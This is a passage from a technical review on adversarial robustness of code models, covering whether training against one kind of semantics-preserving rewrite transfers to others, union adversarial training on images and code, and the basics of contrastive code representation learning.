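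A result on text messages suggests that a model doesn't always overfit to the specific attacks it was trained on. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained a spam filter on two attacks, one inserting visible characters and one inserting invisible ones. Against unseen attacks of the same classes, the filter came within 2.3 percentage points of one trained on the full set of attacks, and slightly beat it on two of them. It should have done much worse if it had learned only the two templates. Its protection against attacks of other classes was weaker and uneven.

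### Moving to another fragile cue

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A model chooses between two labels using three cues. Names point to the correct label in 90% of programs, structure in 80%, and the program's true semantics, which the model can extract only imperfectly, in 70%. Given the label, the cues are right or wrong independently of one another. The model takes a majority vote, so it needs at least two correct cues:

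```
all three right        0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504
only semantics wrong   0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216
only structure wrong   0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.126
only names wrong       0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056
total                                    0.902
```

Its clean accuracy is 90.2%. If an attacker changes the names so that they point to the wrong label in every program, the model is right only when structure and semantics are both right, which happens in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of programs. If the attacker changes the structure in the same way instead, names and semantics must both be right, which happens in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of programs.

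Adversarial training against renaming leaves the model with only structure and semantics to use, because the attacker can overturn any prediction that depends on names. Structure is right and semantics wrong in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of programs, while the reverse is true in 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%, so the best rule is always to follow structure. A model that does this scores 80% both on original programs and under renaming, but 0% when an attacker flips structure. A model that must resist both attacks can use neither names nor structure, so it relies on semantics alone and scores 70% with or without either attack.

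| Model | Original programs | Names flipped | Structure flipped | Both flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (majority vote) | 90.2% | 56% | 63% | 0% |
| Trained against renaming (structure) | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained against both (semantics) | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Training against renaming lowered the model's score by 63 points under a structural attack that never appeared in training. Before that training, the model could use names to get the right answer when the structure was misleading, but it no longer does. Its score doesn't fall when an attacker makes both names and structure misleading, because the ordinary model already scored 0% in that case.

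*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a general version of this situation. When cues are independent, logistic regression gives each one a weight equal to its log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is how often the cue is right. In the example, the weights are 2.20 for names, 1.39 for structure and 0.85 for semantics. Structure and semantics together (2.23) just outweigh names, so the majority vote is also the best possible rule. Randomising the names throughout the training data sets their weight to 0 and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the prediction follows structure whenever structure and semantics disagree. Alavi proves that neutralising a cue this way never lowers accuracy on the worst combination of flipped cues, but can lower it on particular combinations.

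The effect also appears in deep networks. Alavi added eight artificial cues, such as a border and a colour tint, to pictures of cats and dogs, then trained a network on pictures in which four of the cues were random. On pictures where only some of the other four cues were misleading, accuracy fell by 42.4 points. The losses were smaller on bird photographs with two cues, the background and a watermark. Neutralising the background lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and neutralising the watermark lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%.

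These experiments make a large shift more likely, because the artificial cues agreed with the label 95% of the time and Alavi edited every training image. In a simulation where only half of the training inputs were edited, 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Training on a mixture of original and rewritten programs, as Duan and colleagues did, should therefore cause a smaller shift than rewriting the whole training set.

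Adversarial training can push image classifiers towards unreliable cues even when the attacker can change any part of the image. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows why in a linear model. The attack adds a penalty that grows with the size of the model's weights. For an L2 attack, splitting a weight of 1 equally between two features reduces the penalty from 1 to about 0.71, so training favours using an unreliable feature alongside a reliable one. For an L∞ attack, the penalty is the sum of the weights, which stays at 1, and the model shifts towards the unreliable feature only if that feature has a larger scale. In the paper's experiments, twenty adversarially trained networks relied on image backgrounds more than ordinary networks did.

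The direction of the effect depends on the data, however. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) found that L∞ perturbations can reduce reliance on an unreliable feature when its correlation with the label is only moderate. A renaming attack also differs from both cases because it cannot change a program's structure, so the model can safely rely on structure during training.

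### Which cues code models use

A shift can occur in code only if a model has at least two fragile cues it can rely on. In *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2023) found two such cues in vulnerability detectors. They replaced the variable names in each test function with names common in functions of the opposite class, or inserted dead code containing library calls typical of that class. The table gives F1 on Devign.

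| Change to the test functions | CodeBERT | UniXcoder | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Random names | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Five most common names of the opposite class | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Random dead code | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Dead code with calls typical of the opposite class | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

Random changes had almost no effect, so these detectors were reacting to particular names and calls, and hardly at all to the presence of an unfamiliar name or a block of dead code. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) reports a related result for triggers that arise from ordinary training data without any attacker. Removing the token most strongly tied to a label weakened such a trigger far more than removing other tokens did.

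Larger models also rely on names. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, found that misleading names often shift a language model's answer towards the meaning they suggest, even though the program's structure is intact. The effect is smaller when the model can work out the answer from nearby code. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that names are especially influential in summarization, which depends on knowing what a program is for.

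Rahman and colleagues also built detectors that neutralise either names or calls. To classify a function, a detector averages its predictions over 40 randomly chosen training functions that supply different names or calls, so no single set decides the result. For CodeBERT, neutralising names raised F1 under misleading names from 0.52 to 0.58, and neutralising calls raised F1 under misleading calls from 0.52 to 0.62. But they tested each detector only on the cue it neutralised, so the results don't show whether it relied more on the other cue instead. If it did, the detector that neutralises names should do worse than the ordinary model on misleading calls.

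Two findings are evidence against a large shift in code. Neutralising names raised CodeBERT's F1 on original programs from 0.61 to 0.65, whereas in the three-cue example it lowers accuracy by ten points. The extra loss that Risse and Böhme found seems to come mostly from lower clean accuracy, with little change in sensitivity to other transformations. The second finding is weaker than it looks, because many of their transformations were random, and random changes would hardly reveal greater reliance on particular names or calls.

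### Which tokens influence an adversarially trained model

The first version of *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, from February 2020, contains a more direct look at what adversarial training changes. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained sequence model for method naming, using a technique called integrated gradients. It estimates how much each input token contributes to a prediction:

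```
IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫ ∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x_i dα,   α from 0 to 1
```

Here *F* is the probability of the predicted word, *x* is the program's embedding and *x'* is a blank input of zeros. The method moves from the blank input to the real one in 250 small steps and adds up how strongly *F* responds to each component *i* at each step. Summing these totals over the components of a token's embedding gives the token's attribution. The table shows the average attribution, multiplied by 100, for a Java and a Python dataset.

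| Token class | Java, ordinary | Java, adversarial | Python, ordinary | Python, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 1.49 | 2.01 | 0.79 | 1.12 |
| Words (variable names, types) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Operators | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Punctuation | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Brackets | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.09 |
| Numbers | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Ramakrishnan and colleagues interpret this as a shift from syntactic to semantic features. The Java results fit that interpretation, since keywords, words and operators gain influence and brackets lose it. In the Python dataset, keywords also gain influence and brackets lose it, but operators and words fall slightly and the attribution of punctuation doubles.

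The increased weight on keywords could mean that the model better captures what the program does, or that it now relies on another fragile cue. The training transformations renamed or shuffled identifiers, rewrote `true` and `false`, and inserted print statements, but none replaced a loop. Keywords such as `for` and `while` were therefore safe cues during training, and exchanging one kind of loop for another would change them. Testing the same model on exchanged loops would help show which explanation is right.

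The attack on names did not make the model stop using them either, since the attribution of words rose in Java and barely fell in Python. But the class of words includes types as well as variable names, and the attack did not change types. The model also trained on seven transformations and a combination of five of them, so the change in attribution cannot be traced to any one family of transformations.

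### Families that act on different parts of a program

The simplest explanation for why robustness to renaming doesn't carry over to other rewrites is that training against renaming teaches a model only about names. In some cases this follows from the model's design. For example, training against renaming cannot change how code2vec responds to white space, because code2vec's input doesn't include it.

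This account also explains where transfer does occur. Training against renaming protected code2vec against an inserted variable because the inserted variable misleads the model through its name. L2 and L∞ attacks both make small changes to pixels, and training against either helps against the other. The dead code of Rahman and colleagues misled models through the names of library calls, so it may be more like renaming than like a dead loop that calls nothing. On this view, transfer depends on which cue an attack changes, and the usual four families are only a rough guide to that.

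Robustness to one attack can affect robustness to another even when the two attacks act on different features. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that, for a toy image task, robustness to pixel noise and robustness to small shifts are nearly mutually exclusive, because one requires the model to use a feature that the other requires it to ignore.

### A test that would separate the explanations

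Current evidence can distinguish template learning from the other two explanations because experimenters can change a transformation's implementation without changing its type. *Auto-SPT* did this, and its result suggests that template learning is at least part of the problem within a family, although the stronger implementations may also have introduced other kinds of change. Across families, the evidence on code does not yet show whether models shift to another cue or their robustness simply fails to transfer. The image experiments show only that such shifts can happen.

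Accuracy on the attacked cue is not enough to settle this. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out, the usual tests confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut without checking whether it now uses meaningful features. A better experiment could start from vulnerability detection, where names and library calls are both known cues:

1. Train one detector against misleading names, another against misleading calls in a fixed `if (false)` block, and a third for equally long on the original programs.
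2. Test all three on original programs, on both attacks, and on new versions of each attack, such as names from a separate list and calls inside a `while (1 > 2)` block.
3. Randomise each cue separately and record how far the log-odds of the correct label move, as a share of their total on the original program.

The share matters because a cue's absolute weight may not change. In the three-cue example, structure keeps its weight of 1.39 when the names drop out, but its share of the total rises from 31% to 62%. Counting changed predictions could also miss this. When Alavi used that method on the eight-cue network, it found nothing in three of five runs, because the remaining cues outweighed whichever one had changed. The experiment also needs a harmless edit of the same kind for comparison, such as swapping one neutral name for another, since any large edit changes the output somewhat.

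The explanations lead to different results for a detector trained against one attack, compared with the detector trained on original programs:

| Measurement | Template learning | Shift to another cue | Separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to the training attack | smaller | smaller | smaller |
| Accuracy lost to a new version of that attack | unchanged | smaller | smaller |
| Accuracy lost to the other attack | unchanged | larger | unchanged |
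| Share of the log-odds due to the other cue | unchanged | larger | unchanged |

Each loss is measured relative to the detector's own clean accuracy, so that a general decline isn't mistaken for greater sensitivity. Part of this experiment needs no new training, because Rahman and colleagues already have detectors that neutralise names, detectors that neutralise calls, and a test set for each cue. Running each detector on the other cue's test set would show whether neutralising one cue makes a code model more vulnerable through the other, but not whether adversarial training has the same effect.

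## Can a model be trained against many kinds of rewrite at once?

If robustness to one family of rewrites carries over poorly to the others, the obvious remedy is union training, which trains a model against all of them. It often works well for the rewrites it includes. In the most thorough experiment on code, method-naming models trained on eight transformations, applied one at a time, also became more robust to sequences of five. But the sequences used the same eight transformations, so the experiment doesn't test whether the models resist rewrites missing from training.

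### Worst case, average and random choice

Suppose there are *n* types of transformation, and *Q_i* contains every rewrite of type *i*. Let *ℓ_i* be the model's loss on the most harmful rewrite of that type for a given program. Union training can then use three objectives:

```
ℓ_i(w, x, y) = max_(q in Q_i) L(w, q(x), y)

worst case      min_w  E_(x,y)~D [ max_i ℓ_i(w, x, y) ]
average         min_w  E_(x,y)~D [ (1/n) · Σ_i ℓ_i(w, x, y) ]
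random choice   min_w  E_(x,y)~D  E_i [ ℓ_i(w, x, y) ],   each type i equally likely
```

The average and random-choice objectives have the same value, since a uniform random choice gives the average in expectation. Averaging takes more computation because it runs *n* attacks on each program at every step, while random choice runs one and gets a noisier estimate. Picking the details of the rewrite at random as well takes even less computation and makes the method data augmentation with several types of rewrite.

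Minimizing the worst-case loss and minimizing the average loss can lead to different models. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.9 on each of three types of rewrite, and another has losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.7. The second model has the lower average, 0.7, but the higher worst case, so an attacker who can choose the type would do more damage to it.

Testing involves the same choice. Accuracy against the union of attacks is the share of programs on which the model withstands every type of attack. A model that is right on 90% of programs under each of two attacks has an accuracy of between 80% and 90% against their union, depending on how much the failures overlap.

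### Trade-offs in image recognition

Most of the theory comes from work on images. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh construct a toy task in which no classifier can withstand two types of attack. One strong feature usually matches the label, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. An L∞ attack changes every feature a little, which is enough to reverse the weak features but not the strong one. An L1 attack limits only the total change, so it can flip the strong feature but hardly affects the sum of the weak ones. They prove that every classifier has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

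In the three-cue example, a model trained against two attacks could still use a program's semantics, which neither attack could change. The toy task has no such third feature. Code tasks should be more like the three-cue example when the label depends only on what a program does, as in clone detection. Every semantics-preserving rewrite then preserves the evidence for the label, although a model may be unable to extract it. In authorship attribution, the label depends on style, so a broad enough set of rewrites could remove all the evidence.

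The trade-off was milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks with the worst-case objective on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR10, a network trained against both L∞ and L1 attacks had a union accuracy of 61.1%. Networks trained against only one of these attacks reached 71.0% on L∞ and 66.2% on L1, so a single network could have reached a union accuracy of 66.2% if there were no trade-off. On MNIST, a network trained against both L∞ attacks and small rotations and shifts had a union accuracy of 83.8%, compared with a possible 91.4% without a trade-off. The average objective did slightly worse than the worst-case objective in both experiments.

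Training on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together gave a union accuracy of only about 50% on MNIST. Part of the reason was gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become less useful to attacks without the network becoming robust. The network learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, so gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks had no gradient to follow during training. Attacks that don't use gradients still worked.

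*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) improved the search for harmful examples. Ordinary worst-case training runs each attack separately to the end and keeps the most harmful result. Their method, multi steepest descent, tries one small step of each attack type, keeps the step that raises the loss most, and repeats from there. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the union covering L∞, L2 and L1 attacks.

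| Training | Clean accuracy, CIFAR10 | Union, CIFAR10 | Union, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 83.3 | 15.6 | 3.7 |
| L2 only | 90.2 | 27.5 | 0.4 |
| L1 only | 73.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 84.6 | 40.6 | 34.9 |
| Worst case | 81.0 | 34.9 | 42.1 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 47.0 | 58.4 |

All three union methods did much better than training on a single attack. The average objective beat the worst-case objective on CIFAR10 but lost to it on MNIST, even though the worst-case objective is supposed to maximize union accuracy. It was also hard to tune. On MNIST, only 10% of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried gave a union accuracy above 40%, while with multi steepest descent, about 40% of settings gave a union accuracy above 50%. Some of the apparent conflict between attacks therefore came from poor optimization and went away with a better search.

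More recent work still finds conflicts between attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) fine-tuned on one perturbation type after another and recorded how each changed robustness to every type. Training on one type usually improved robustness to it but often reduced robustness to others. In a few cases it also reduced robustness to the type used in training, perhaps because fine-tuning was still unstable at that stage.

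### Eight transformations with blanks

In the main experiment on union training for code, Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained method-naming models against the eight transformations below. `HOLE` marks a blank for the attacker to fill. The last two columns show how many F1 points ordinarily trained models lost to each transformation on one Java dataset when the attacker used gradients to fill the blank. The sequence model, seq2seq, reads the program as a series of word fragments.

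| Transformation | Change to the program | Loss, seq2seq | Loss, code2seq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try/catch wrapper | puts the whole body in a `try` block and names the caught exception `HOLE` | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Dead code | adds `if (false) { int HOLE = 0; }` at the start or end | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| Print statement | prints the text `"HOLE"` at the start or end | 6.1 | 10.2 |
| Field renaming | renames one field to `HOLE` | 5.4 | 2.0 |
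| Parameter renaming | renames one parameter to `HOLE` | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Local variable renaming | renames one local variable to `HOLE` | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Boolean replacement | replaces `true` with an expression such as `"HOLE" == "HOLE"` | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Loop unrolling | unrolls one `while` loop by one step | 0.0 | 0.4 |

This list covers changes to names and inserted code well, but it includes few structural rewrites and no formatting changes. Loop unrolling is the clearest structural rewrite, but it does so little damage by itself that training has almost no lost performance to restore. The try/catch wrapper also changes the syntax tree, but it leaves the original statements intact. The other seven transformations each have a blank for a name or a piece of text, so the gradient search looks for a harmful word to fill it, regardless of the transformation's family.

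Ramakrishnan and colleagues call a program with blanks a sketch. Renaming the parameter of `countPositive` and then adding dead code gives a sketch with two blanks:

```java
int countPositive(int[] HOLE1) {
    if (false) { int HOLE2 = 0; }
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < HOLE1.length; i++) {
        if (HOLE1[i] > 0) {
            total = total + 1;
        }
    }
    return total;
}
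```

Their attacker may apply a sequence of *k* transformations. It searches in two stages because gradients can help to choose a word but not a sequence:

1. List every sequence of *k* transformations and apply each to the program, leaving the blanks open.
2. Fill the blanks with one step of the gradient search of Yefet and colleagues, averaging the gradient over all places where a blank occurs and using different words for different blanks.
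3. Keep the completed program with the highest loss.

A set *T* of transformations gives |*T*|^*k* possible sequences of *k* steps, so eight transformations and five steps give 8⁵ = 32,768. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that finding the worst sequence is PSPACE-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

### One transformation per batch

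Training on all five-step sequences would be infeasible, because each of the four datasets has 150,000 training programs and would need about 4.9 billion sketches. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore train with *k* = 1, which needs at most eight sketches per program. They choose new words for the blanks after every epoch for seq2seq and after every second epoch for code2seq.

They also simplify the choice of transformation. The worst-case objective would choose the most harmful one for each program, but they choose one for the whole batch, the group of programs in a single training step:

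```
min_w  E_B [ max_t  Σ_((x,y) in B)  L(w, t(r_x, x), y) ]
```

Here *B* is the batch, *t* is one of the eight transformations, and *r_x* is the word that the gradient search chose for program *x*. Suppose a batch has two programs. Renaming gives them losses of 3.0 and 0.2, and dead code gives them losses of 1.0 and 1.5. Choosing the transformation with the highest loss for each program selects renaming for the first and dead code for the second, for a total loss of 4.5. Choosing one transformation for the whole batch selects renaming for both, because its total loss is 3.2 and dead code's is 2.5. The model then trains on an easy version of the second program, with a loss of only 0.2.

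A transformation that is rarely the most harmful for a whole batch will then rarely appear in training. Loop unrolling probably almost never appeared, so "trained against eight transformations" may overstate the variety. A count of how often each transformation was used in training would show whether it does.

The final loss gives a weight of 0.4 to the original programs and 0.6 to the transformed ones, to protect clean accuracy.

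### Results for method naming

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested on 20,000 programs from each dataset. The one-step attack tries all eight transformations on every program and keeps the most harmful. The five-step attack does the same with ten randomly sampled sequences, because trying every possible sequence would take too long. They ran both attacks again on the newly trained model, which avoids the problem with stored examples. The table shows F1 before and after adversarial training.

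| Model | Dataset | Original programs | One-step attack | Five-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | java-small | 37.8 → 40.7 | 23.3 → 32.0 | 11.5 → 26.3 |
| seq2seq | CodeSearchNet Java | 32.3 → 37.8 | 17.2 → 32.8 | 9.8 → 29.7 |
| seq2seq | CodeSearchNet Python | 28.9 → 36.2 | 16.2 → 32.2 | 10.4 → 29.4 |
| seq2seq | Py150k (Python) | 34.3 → 41.8 | 22.0 → 37.1 | 16.5 → 33.4 |
| code2seq | java-small | 41.4 → 43.6 | 24.6 → 31.6 | 15.5 → 27.3 |
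| code2seq | CodeSearchNet Java | 39.2 → 40.6 | 19.6 → 27.5 | 12.1 → 22.0 |
| code2seq | CodeSearchNet Python | 37.4 → 37.3 | 21.0 → 23.8 | 15.6 → 20.6 |
| code2seq | Py150k (Python) | 39.7 → 40.2 | 23.7 → 29.5 | 18.2 → 25.1 |

On CodeSearchNet Java, F1 for seq2seq rose by 15.6 points under the one-step attack and by 19.9 under the five-step attack. Part of the gain is a general improvement, since F1 on the original programs also rose, by 5.5 points. The rest is greater robustness, since the one-step attack now lowers F1 by 5.0 points instead of 15.1, and the five-step attack lowers it by 8.1 instead of 22.5.

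The gains for code2seq were smaller, especially in Python. Ramakrishnan and colleagues conjecture that this is because code2seq predicts from sampled paths through the syntax tree, and a single transformation can change several paths. This may be part of the reason, but on java-small the two models' gains under the five-step attack differ by only about three points. Yefet and colleagues also used adversarial training to make code2vec, which uses such paths too, much more robust to renaming.

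Adversarial training helped seq2seq more than code2seq, and more than half of that gap appears even without an attack. On CodeSearchNet Python, it raised F1 under the one-step attack by 16.0 points for seq2seq and 2.8 for code2seq, a difference of 13.2. On the original programs, it raised F1 by 7.3 points for seq2seq and lowered it by 0.1 for code2seq, a difference of 7.4. The conjecture about paths doesn't explain this part of the gap.

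The experiment also compares ways of choosing the training rewrites. The table gives F1 under attack on CodeSearchNet Java.

| Training | seq2seq, one step | seq2seq, five steps | code2seq, one step | code2seq, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.2 | 9.8 | 19.6 | 12.1 |
| Augmentation, random transformation | 21.4 | 15.6 | 19.7 | 11.8 |
| Worst transformation for the batch, random words | 30.1 | 25.1 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
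| Worst transformation for the batch, gradient-chosen words | 32.8 | 29.7 | 27.5 | 22.0 |

Augmentation did not make code2seq more robust, but training on the worst transformation helped both models, even when random words filled the blanks. For seq2seq, choosing the worst transformation accounts for most of the gain, though not on every dataset. On java-small, augmentation made seq2seq about as robust as worst-case training with random words did, and slightly more robust to five-step attacks. Gradient-chosen words gave the best results on all four datasets under both gradient-guided attacks.

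### New combinations of familiar rewrites

The five-step results show that a model doesn't have to train on long sequences to become more robust to them. This matters because an attacker can easily combine rewrites, and some do more damage in combination. Loop unrolling is almost harmless alone but makes the other transformations more effective. However, the test covers only new combinations of the eight templates used in training, so it doesn't measure robustness to new families of rewrites.

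Random sampling probably underestimates the harm done by the worst sequence. Ramakrishnan and colleagues increased the sample from 10 sequences to 50 for seq2seq on CodeSearchNet Java, and F1 fell from 29.7 to 27.4, with smaller drops at each increase. They conclude that the attack was close to saturation. But 50 sequences are about 0.15% of the total, and shrinking drops under random sampling are weak evidence of what a directed search would find. The beam search in *Auto-SPT*, which builds on the most harmful versions found so far, would be a harder test.

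Results on images also give reason for caution about combinations. Tramèr and Boneh attacked union-trained networks with mixtures in which each attack type had only part of its usual strength. Mixing L∞ noise with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy on MNIST from 83.8% to 62.6%, but mixing L∞ and L1 noise on CIFAR10 lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Resistance to the separate attacks carried over to some combinations much better than to others. On CodeSearchNet Java, applying five full transformations instead of one lowered the trained seq2seq model's score by only 3.1 points, perhaps because these transformations mislead the model mostly through words.

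*Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) uses a similar test with more structural rewrites. Its six transformations convert between loop types in both directions, reverse branches, rewrite increments in two ways, and rename variables. Each training example has one transformation applied, while the test applies all six in turn. On a C++ clone detection test, the trained version of CodeBERT scored 5.84 percentage points higher than the original, although the extra pretraining included no C or C++ programs. The gain therefore carried over to another language as well as to new combinations of rewrites. The paper cautions that the test doesn't measure robustness to arbitrary rewrites.

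Evidence on rewrite types left out of the training mixture is weaker and less encouraging. Risse and Böhme found that training on nine transformations restored some accuracy on a tenth, but the nine often included one similar to it. In *Auto-SPT*, training on a random choice among four types gave little protection against sequences of twenty new ones. Ramakrishnan and colleagues could hold out a whole family by training only on their renamings and testing on inserted dead code whose blanks are filled with fixed, neutral words, so that the insertion attack doesn't become another renaming attack.

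### Adversarial training on type prediction

Bielik and Vechev (*Adversarial Robustness for Code*, 2020) had much less success with adversarial training alone. Their models predict the types of expressions in JavaScript and TypeScript, for instance whether a variable holds a number or a string. The attack renames variables and object fields, substitutes constants, and makes structural changes such as adding function parameters, wrapping expressions or inserting dead code. A few of these edits, such as replacing 2 with 7, change what the program does but not the expression's type.

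For each prediction, the test tries 1,000 sets of renamings and substitutions, then another 300 that add structural changes. Robustness is the percentage of predictions that are correct on every version tried.

| Model | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2 | 87.5 | 44.9 | 51.9 |
| DeepTyper | 88.4 | 87.1 | 52.4 | 55.1 |
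| GCN | 82.6 | 81.9 | 49.1 | 49.3 |
| GNT | 89.3 | 88.3 | 47.4 | 50.0 |
| GGNN | 86.7 | 86.1 | 52.1 | 57.9 |

Robustness rose by 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points. For GCN and DeepTyper, the gain was at most about as large as the variation between training runs, so it may not be real.

Bielik and Vechev blame the size of the input. Their models process a whole program, which can be hundreds of lines long, so one edit can affect every prediction. But their test is also much stricter than the one-step test on method naming. A single failure in 1,300 attempts counts against the model, while F1 gives partial credit. Their training attack is also weaker, because it explores only 20 modifications per example in each epoch, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe it as a greedy search with few candidates. The two studies therefore don't show that adding structural rewrites makes union training fail.

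Bielik and Vechev added three things to adversarial training:

- The model may abstain when it is unsure, so it doesn't have to learn a robust answer to every question.
- An optimization step removes connections from the program graph that the prediction doesn't need. To predict the type of a `parseInt` call, for example, a model may need only the function's name and the fact that it has two arguments.
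- Several models train in sequence. Each one predicts the types it is sure of and writes them into the program, and the next uses them to predict harder ones.

With all three additions and a final model that answers every remaining question, robustness reached 67.0% for GGNN, and clean accuracy was 87.7%, a percentage point higher than after ordinary training. When the models could abstain freely, robustness exceeded 99%, but they abstained on about 70% of the examples. Abstaining counts as robust, so a model that never answered would score 100%.

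Removing connections could help with families of rewrites missing from training. If a part of the program no longer influences a prediction, no rewrite confined to that part can change the prediction, whether it alters names or structure. But the method chooses which connections to keep based on the types of syntax-tree nodes they join, and a structural rewrite can change those types. The evaluation did not test this on a held-out family, because it used the same list of modifications as the training.

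### Fifteen operators for clone detection

The broadest of these training sets for code comes from *Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021). The paper's system, CloneGen, has fifteen operators, including renaming, rewriting loops and branches, reordering, adding junk code and deleting comments. CloneGen selects which operators to apply and where using four strategies: random search, a genetic algorithm, Markov chain Monte Carlo (a random search that favours promising changes), and reinforcement learning.

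They transformed 52,000 C programs with each strategy and tested three clone detectors. They then ran the strategies again, added a quarter of each new set to the original training data, and retrained the detectors. The table shows F1 before and after retraining.

| Test programs | TextLSTM | ASTNN | TBCCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.991 → 0.995 | 0.977 → 0.979 | 0.990 → 0.983 |
| Random search | 0.882 → 0.989 | 0.701 → 0.920 | 0.891 → 0.961 |
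| Genetic algorithm | 0.666 → 0.952 | 0.592 → 0.879 | 0.739 → 0.949 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.877 → 0.989 | 0.676 → 0.897 | 0.908 → 0.961 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.502 → 0.941 | 0.530 → 0.867 | 0.863 → 0.872 |

The gains are large, except for TBCCD on programs made with reinforcement learning. There, precision improved, but the retrained detector missed slightly more clones (recall fell from 0.871 to 0.842).

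However, the test is easy in several ways. The training and test rewrites use the same fifteen operators and start from the same 52,000 programs, so a retrained detector may recognise a program it has already seen in another form. The test programs also stay the same after retraining, so the attack cannot adapt. The reinforcement learning strategy, for instance, gets its feedback from an ordinary LSTM clone detector, which may be why it was so effective against TextLSTM at first.

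Zhang and colleagues also tested two groups of operators separately. One group adds junk code, splits constants and deletes comments, and the other contains the remaining twelve operators. Retraining raised F1 on both groups for all three detectors, but the training data always included both groups. Training on one group and testing on the other would have measured transfer with little extra work.

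### Costs in accuracy and computing

Union training reduced clean accuracy only slightly, if at all, in these three studies on code. The largest loss was 1.3 percentage points, for DeepTyper, and seq2seq gained up to 7.5 points of F1. In the three-cue example, by contrast, training against two attacks lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points because the model could no longer rely on either cue. Real models may avoid such a loss because the attacks are too weak to make names useless, or because training also includes the original programs. The small loss would then be a sign of incomplete robustness as well as good news.

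In the image experiments, networks trained on one attack usually resisted that attack better than networks trained on several. None of the three code studies makes this comparison, so we don't know whether a model trained on eight transformations is less robust to renaming than a model trained on renaming alone.

Computing time limits how many types a union can include. Worst-case and average training need an attack for every type, so the time they take grows in proportion to the number of types. Sequences take far longer. For code2seq, Ramakrishnan and colleagues took about 190 minutes to prepare and test ten five-step sequences on 20,000 programs. At that rate, all 32,768 sequences would take more than a year for one model and dataset. Bielik and Vechev train models sequentially, so training ten models takes ten times as long as training one.

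CloneGen took 0.88 hours to transform its 52,000 programs by random search, but 168 hours with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning found more harmful rewrites for all three detectors, but the training data mixed all four strategies, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra 167 hours made the retrained detectors more robust.

Choosing the right types of rewrite may matter more than including all of them. Liu and colleagues altered the English descriptions in code generation tasks and found that the two most effective fine-tuning strategies were training on character-level changes alone and training on a mixture of all levels. Whether one kind of program rewrite could similarly replace a mixture is still an open question. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code intelligence, calls for transformation engines that are scalable, diverse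 and provably correct. Such engines would make it easier to combine more types of rewrite in training, but testing whether this helps against an unfamiliar rewrite would still require leaving some types out.

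## Does teaching a model that rewritten programs are equivalent help with unseen rewrites?

Researchers can train a model to represent a program and its rewritten version alike, rather than to give the rewritten version the right label. Models trained this way handle new combinations of familiar rewrites better, and part of the gain carries over to programming languages in which they never trained on rewritten programs. There is less evidence about types of rewrites left out of training, and most of it is discouraging. In the most direct test, training on other rewrites gave no visible protection against variable renaming.

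### How contrastive learning works

A code model usually turns a program into a vector before it predicts anything. Contrastive learning trains the part of the model that produces this vector, called the encoder. It pulls the vectors of two versions of the same program together and pushes the vectors of different programs apart. Jain, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Code Representation Learning*, applied this method to JavaScript functions, using a loss called InfoNCE:

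```
loss = −log [ exp(q · k⁺ / t) / ( exp(q · k⁺ / t) + Σ exp(q · k⁻ / t) ) ]
```

Here *q* is the vector of one version of a program, *k⁺* is the vector of another version of the same program, and each *k⁻* is the vector of a different program. The dot product measures how similar two vectors are. The temperature *t* controls how much small differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability of picking *k⁺* as the match for *q* from all the candidates.

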